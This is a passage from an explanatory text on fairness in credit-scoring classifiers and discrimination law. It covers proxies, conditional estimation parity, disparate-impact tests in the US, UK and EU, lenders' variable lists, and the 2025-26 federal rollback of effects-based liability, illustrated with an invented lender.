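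The tribunal rejected the use of residence and gender for different reasons. A lender might one day produce evidence that justifies using residence, but no evidence could justify using gender. Sargeant and Magnusson obscure this difference slightly when they say the tribunal thought gender should not be part of the true process behind repayment, since a legal prohibition can't change what causes people to default. Their own category of protected features, which are barred even if they predict the outcome, describes the ruling better.

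The tribunal also said that creditworthiness concerns an individual's own finances and behaviour, and that a lender may not decide solely by applying to one person a probability drawn from other people. Taken literally, this could rule out every classifier, since even the invented lender's figure of 0.86 for steady earners comes from other people. A workable reading depends mainly on the word "solely", and also on the difference between a fact about what someone earns and a fact about which population they belong to. FIN-FSA reads Finnish law in roughly this way, since it accepts statistical methods as a complement to verified information about a customer's finances.

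Svea Ekonomi's Finnish manager told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, that credit decisions always rest on an individual overall assessment and that many other companies used similar scoring. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the company did not ask applicants about their income. The second was apparently true, since the Ombudsman also believed that other lenders did the same, and planned to examine them, according to the statement that Equinet published. In 2020 FIN-FSA reminded all banks that they remain responsible for a score even if they buy it from someone else.

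The lender's numbers show how poor this kind of scoring is. If the lender knew only each applicant's group and district, not income, it would score everyone in group A at 0.78 and everyone in group B at 0.56. With a threshold of 0.7, it would lend to 200 unsteady earners from group A, who repay at a rate of 0.6, and refuse 200 steady earners from group B, who repay at a rate of 0.8.

### Conditional estimation parity

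Sargeant and Magnusson draw a general measure from this reasoning. They think that a court should distinguish a real difference in risk from a mistake in estimating it. If *p̂* is a model's estimate of someone's chance of repaying and *p* is the true chance given everything that matters, the error is

*ε* = *p̂* − *p*.

A model satisfies conditional estimation parity if, among people with the same legitimate features, the average error does not depend on their group:

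E[*ε* | *G*, *x*<sub>l</sub>] = E[*ε* | *x*<sub>l</sub>].

Sargeant and Magnusson hold the modeller responsible only for the part of the gap between prediction and outcome that better data or a better model could have removed. If someone with a true 0.9 probability of repaying defaults by chance, an estimate of 0.9 was still correct.

The table compares two models for the invented lender, taking the repayment rates in its data as the true chances.

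| Applicants | True chance | Estimate from income alone | Error | Estimate from group alone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| B, steady | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| A, unsteady | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| B, unsteady | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 | 0.56 | +0.16 |

The model that uses only group underestimates steady earners from both groups, but it underestimates those from group B by twice as much. This difference is a numerical example of the complaint in the Finnish case.

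The income-only model also fails, but in the other direction. It gives all steady earners the same estimate although their true chances differ by 0.1, so its errors differ by 0.1 too. A model with all the features makes no errors and therefore passes, even though it discriminates directly. Under conditional statistical parity, the income-only model passes and the model with all the features fails. Sargeant and Magnusson show that the two measures agree only if people with the same legitimate features have the same true chances, whatever their group.

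They avoid endorsing the all-features model by telling developers to use only legitimate features from the start. If a gap remains, developers should look for other legitimate features that explain it, such as savings, and consider not using the model if they find none. This advice is sensible, but it means the measure alone is not enough to determine which models are lawful, because someone must first apply the list of barred features.

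A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes *p*, so nobody can calculate the error directly. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that a court can act as an "oracle". In the Finnish case, the scoring still ranked the two language groups differently after accounting for legitimate features. They read the tribunal as holding that the groups had no legitimate difference in creditworthiness, which would make the difference in scores error. But the provider gave Swedish speakers more points because fewer of them had bad credit records. The tribunal may have meant that a lender must not act on such a difference, which is a rule about conduct and can't be used to measure anyone's error.

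Both the estimate and the recorded outcome can be wrong. Sargeant and Magnusson add a second comparison for cases where a model predicts a stand-in for what the lender cares about. A bad credit record is a stand-in because it is not the same as failing to pay for these building materials. If the gap between the two is larger for one group, the lender could misjudge that group even if the model predicted the records perfectly.

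### Laws that name inputs or proxies

Most discrimination statutes predate machine learning and don't mention a classifier's inputs. A few recent rules do, and they regulate different stages of a classifier's development and use.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024, with effect from January 2026, to cover employers' use of artificial intelligence. The amendment prohibits uses that have the effect of discriminating, and also prohibits using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The second prohibition restricts how ZIP codes can be used as an input, but does not ban them outright. An employer that uses a ZIP code to estimate travelling time could argue that it isn't using it as a proxy, and a claimant could answer that the model still responds to race. The outcome depends on which meaning of "proxy" a court adopts.

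California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This is the loosest of the meanings described earlier, and far wider than the British exact proxy. District, with a correlation of 0.6, might well qualify. The regulations prohibit automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, only if they discriminate, so not every proxy is unlawful. Testing for bias can count in an employer's favour, which gives employers a reason to audit.

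US health regulators chose a third approach in 2024. They required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A standard example is an older kidney-function formula that adjusted its result for black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant. The rule regulated these inputs without banning them, which makes sense in medicine because a correct diagnosis often depends on sex and age. Federal agencies have since been rewriting their discrimination rules, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

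European data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems, a class that includes most credit scoring, so that they could look for bias and correct it. A bank that bought its model from a supplier could not use the exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems, on the ground that bias can arise there too. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, says the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems will apply later, in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

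| Rule | Inputs to the decision | Training and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bars ZIP codes used as a proxy | No specific rule on data |
| California | Bars proxies that discriminate | Gives weight to testing for bias |
| US health rule (2024) | Requires providers to find protected inputs and reduce the risk | No specific rule on data |
| EU AI Act | Leaves this to discrimination law | Permits sensitive data to find and correct bias |

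Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the strict conditions attached to the European permission: the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A lender could therefore use ethnic origin to compare approval rates, and perhaps to average its effect out of a model, but could not keep the data for other purposes. The duty to delete is awkward for a lender whose applicants change from year to year, because next year's audit will need the same information again. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender could already audit for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

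## Neutral features with unequal effects in law

Most features a lender uses are neither protected attributes nor exact proxies for them. Using income or district is not direct discrimination unless the lender picks the feature because of whom it excludes, but it can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others. Courts look first for an unequal effect, then for a justification, and then for a less harmful way of meeting the same need.

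### The American test

The US test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded a larger share of black people than white people, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court still held that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them.

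In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win. In *Wards Cove*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, it held that claimants must identify the specific practice that causes a gap, and that they also bear the burden of persuading the court on the employer's justification. Congress reversed the second point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and left the first in place. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps that a case now follows:

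1. The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller impact.

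The Act defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", which is why people still argue about how much an employer has to prove.

Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 include a rule of thumb for the first step. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The guidelines cover employment, but lenders calculate the same ratio. If the invented lender uses income alone, it approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of 0.67. Income therefore fails the first step even though everyone accepts it as a legitimate feature, and the legality of using it depends on the justification.

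### Two height requirements

Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches (157 cm) tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds (54 kg). Together, these rules would have excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state said height and weight were related to strength, but it offered no evidence of this. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected the requirements and pointed out that if the state wanted strong guards, it could test applicants' strength.

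In the UK and the EU, an employer has to show that a rule with an unequal effect is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The aim must reflect a real need, and the rule must be suitable for achieving it and go no further than necessary. British courts also weigh the benefit of the rule against the harm it does to the disadvantaged group.

The European Court of Justice applied this test to height in *Kalliri* (2017). Greece required all applicants to its police schools to be at least 1.70 m tall and turned away a woman who was 1.68 m. The Court accepted that an effective police force was a legitimate aim. But some police work, such as directing traffic, does not seem to need much physical force, and height does not guarantee strength even where strength matters. The Court suggested that fitness tests could achieve the aim with less disadvantage to women, and left the final decision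 to the Greek court.

It also noted that the Greek police had used a lower minimum for women until 2003. A lower minimum for women would reduce the unequal effect, but it would make the decision depend on sex, so it would not meet the definition of a legitimate classifier. A fitness test would not depend on sex, although it might also exclude more women than men and would then need its own justification.

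| Question | US employment law | UK and EU law |
|---|---|---|
| What must the claimant show? | That a specific practice causes a disparate impact | That a neutral rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage |
| What can justify the rule? | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A legitimate aim and proportionate means |
| Who has to deal with alternatives? | The claimant, at the third step | The employer, as part of the justification |
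| Does the court weigh harm against benefit? | Not as a separate step | Yes |

Which side has the burden of proof on alternatives matters a great deal when the rule is a classifier. An American claimant may have to propose a better model without access to the lender's data, whereas a British lender has to show that it could not reasonably have used a less harmful one.

British claimants also do not need to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a test for promotion at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the gap could be enough even without an explanation. This helps people who challenge a model with hundreds of features, because they may be able to show a gap in its decisions long before they can identify which features produce it.

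### Why no list of features can express the test

An airline has a better reason than a prison to set a minimum height, because its pilots have to reach the controls. In *Boyd v. Ozark Air Lines* (1977), American courts made an airline lower its minimum height for pilots from 5 feet 7 inches to 5 feet 5 inches, the height that its cockpits required. Whether a height rule was justified depended on the job and the exact minimum, so a fixed list of legitimate features could not have settled both cases. Including height would have allowed Alabama's rule, while excluding it would have prevented the airline from using a justified one.

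Whether a rule has an unequal effect depends on the population. If the invented lender's two groups were spread evenly across the North and the South, a rule about district would affect them equally and need no justification. The justification for a rule also depends on the available alternatives. If the lender could cheaply obtain data on savings, and savings predicted repayment better than district with a smaller gap between the groups, the lender could lose its justification for using district even though nothing about district had changed.

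How a lender records a feature also matters. The length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but can reveal their age. Sharma suggests that a lender could trim the values so that the feature no longer reveals age but still helps with prediction. A court could reject the original feature and accept the trimmed one. Dutta and colleagues exempt "critical features", an idea they borrow from business necessity. As with any list of exemptions, someone has to decide what goes on it before the calculation starts.

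### Green, yellow and red variables

Lenders use lists anyway. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how American lenders check their models for discrimination. One regulator said that institutions often keep three lists of variables:

| List | Meaning | Likely place in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
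| Green | Has a clear and defensible relationship to credit | Income |
| Yellow | Needs further analysis | District |
| Red | Not allowed in models | Group |

Reviewers check whether a variable is a protected attribute, is intuitively connected to creditworthiness, or is highly correlated with a protected attribute. These criteria can conflict. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma reports that lenders have agreed to treat them as acceptable.

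The lists are mainly meant to prevent disparate treatment. Black and colleagues found that lenders separately test the effects of their riskiest models, such as those used to approve or price loans. A lender can therefore accept every feature in a model and still reject the model because of its effects.

Nobody has standardised the second test. Many lenders compare approval rates or average scores, but one lawyer's institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates. It considers the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no larger than the past gap. This test is so forgiving that the invented lender would pass even if it used group membership as an input, because its predictions would match each group's record exactly.

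One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If a model shows a disparate impact, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that their main method was to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. This is what happens if the invented lender starts with income and district:

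| Model | Correct decisions | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and district | 71.0% | 92% | 52% | 0.57 |
| Without district | 69.0% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Without income | 67.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The result depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. If it accepts a loss of one percentage point, it keeps both features. At two points, it can drop district. At four, it could drop income, but it would then approve everybody, because most people in each district repay.

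A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The question is fair, but a lender might answer that the two losses add up.

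The business side of a firm usually makes the final decision and can overrule its fair lending team. Many firms withhold data on race and sex from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer said that modellers could be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong with it. At another firm, modellers can run an automatic estimate of bias only a limited number of times, because someone who ran it 150 times could start to work out the demographic information behind it.

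### Federal changes since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 set a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Federal agencies have since rewritten many of their rules.

In one of the largest changes, a credit rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test". The regulation had referred to this test since 1977, according to National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under the earlier official commentary, a practice with an unequal effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less unequal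 effect. Under the new commentary, a neutral feature is a problem only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

Other agencies changed their rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that prohibits race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department announced in July 2026 that it would remove several disparate-impact provisions. According to Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, these provisions had mattered most in school discipline, where black students are more likely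 to be suspended or expelled. The Transportation Department had announced a similar step in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission dropped its disparate-impact cases. The agency said it did so because cases without proof of intent exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

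The 1978 employment guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional on 9 June 2026. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission also voted that month to withdraw its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). In July it had moved to stop collecting yearly figures on the make-up of employers' workforces, ending a requirement that ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes as 60 years old. Without those figures, outsiders would find it harder to spot an unequal effect.

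### What agencies cannot change by rule

An agency can withdraw its own regulations and stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. How much it can change the effects test therefore depends on whether the test comes from a regulation, a statute or a court decision.

| Area | Source of the effects test | What an agency can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | The 1991 Act | Its guidelines and its own cases |
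| Housing | The Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the Fair Housing Act | Its regulations and its own cases |
| Credit | Regulation B and lower courts' readings of the credit statute | The regulation and its own cases |
| Federally funded programmes (Title VI) | Agency regulations | The test itself |

The changes to Title VI are the most complete. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so once an agency removes its regulation, little remains to enforce.

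Crowell & Moring point out that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not have the force of law, so employees can still sue under Title VII. Borrowers can still sue over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act.

Credit is the hardest case to predict. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not to effects. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs* and amended it several times without objecting to the effects test. The CFPB's textual argument is reasonable, but according to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently read the statute to cover effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that,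 since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Before the October lawsuit, the National Fair Housing Alliance had asked a federal court to vacate the rule.

In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change the protections in state law. They consider disparate-impact liability constitutional and intend to keep enforcing it. Their guidance creates no new rights, but they warn businesses that following the new federal policy may not protect them from a state lawsuit.

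Still, the federal changes may affect lenders' behaviour more than the surviving lawsuits do. Black and colleagues' interviewees said regular federal inspections drove their work much more than the fear of private litigation. One lawyer said their institution would not review its models for discrimination if it faced no legal risk. The interviews took place before the CFPB finalised its rule, so they cannot show how many lenders have cut back since.

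### The dispute over liability for effects

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that liability for effects pushes employers to discriminate. Almost any job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so an employer that fears being sued has a reason to watch the racial balance of its workforce and adjust its decisions. The office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

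To avoid this problem, the office would treat unequal effects only as evidence of hidden intent. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful, and a claimant would have to find an alternative that worked equally well, taking cost into account. Background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements would be presumed to be job-related.

This version is hard to reconcile with the cases it interprets. Duke Power required a high school education, the kind of rule the office now presumes lawful. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Alabama's height rule is harder for the office to explain. A connection between height and strength is at least plausible, which might be enough under the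 office's standard, but the Supreme Court rejected the rule because the state had no evidence of the connection.

The office also relies on *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. In the 1991 Act, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The office's reading has some support, because four justices had used similar language a year earlier, but it is weaker than its opinion suggests.

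The attorneys general agree that looking at effects can expose disguised intentional discrimination. They also value it as a way to find unconscious prejudice and remove barriers that serve no good purpose. They think a useless requirement that keeps black applicants out of a job is unfair to them whatever the employer intended. They stress that the law prohibits only unjustified effects. An employer can keep a test that predicts performance, which should reduce the pressure to use quotas.

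Both sides have a point about incentives. A justification protects an employer only if the employer can afford to prove it, and a small firm might find it cheaper to change its hiring than to commission a study. But if any plausible reason is enough, employers have little reason to check whether their requirements work. A stronger answer to the office's worry is to make justification cheaper and clearer, for example by telling lenders how much accuracy they must be willing to give up. Several of the people Black and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to specify that amount.

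### Whether the list of inputs now matters more

Under the new credit rule, federal regulators look for intentional discrimination, so they have more reason to ask which features a lender uses and why. Lenders' red lists still help answer that question, but the search for less discriminatory models has lost much of its federal support. In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's examples of presumptively job-related requirements are close to a green list. In both areas, federal agencies now read the law as depending more on sorting inputs and less on measuring results.

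But the agencies' test depends on intention, which cannot be determined from a list of features either. The invented lender could defend its use of district by saying that its software selected it because it helped predict repayment. If the lender did not intend to disadvantage group B, the new commentary would not prohibit using district, even though district helps predict repayment only because it reveals group. A lender that puts district on its red list is therefore doing more than the rule requires.

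Removing district could create a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a race-neutral action counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts applied this argument to lending, an unsteady earner from group A in the North who would have got a loan under the old model could complain that the lender dropped district to help group B. The lender would be safer if its reason for dropping district was that it could not explain why the feature should matter. Testing for unequal effects could also count against the lender. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty can add to a firm's risk.

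How much the list matters now depends on the type of loan and where the lender operates. A mortgage lender anywhere in the country must still consider the effects of its features under the Fair Housing Act. A car lender in New York must consider them too. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the state's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. But Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute, according to the National Consumer Law Center, so a car lender there could be liable for the effects of using district only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the federal statute.
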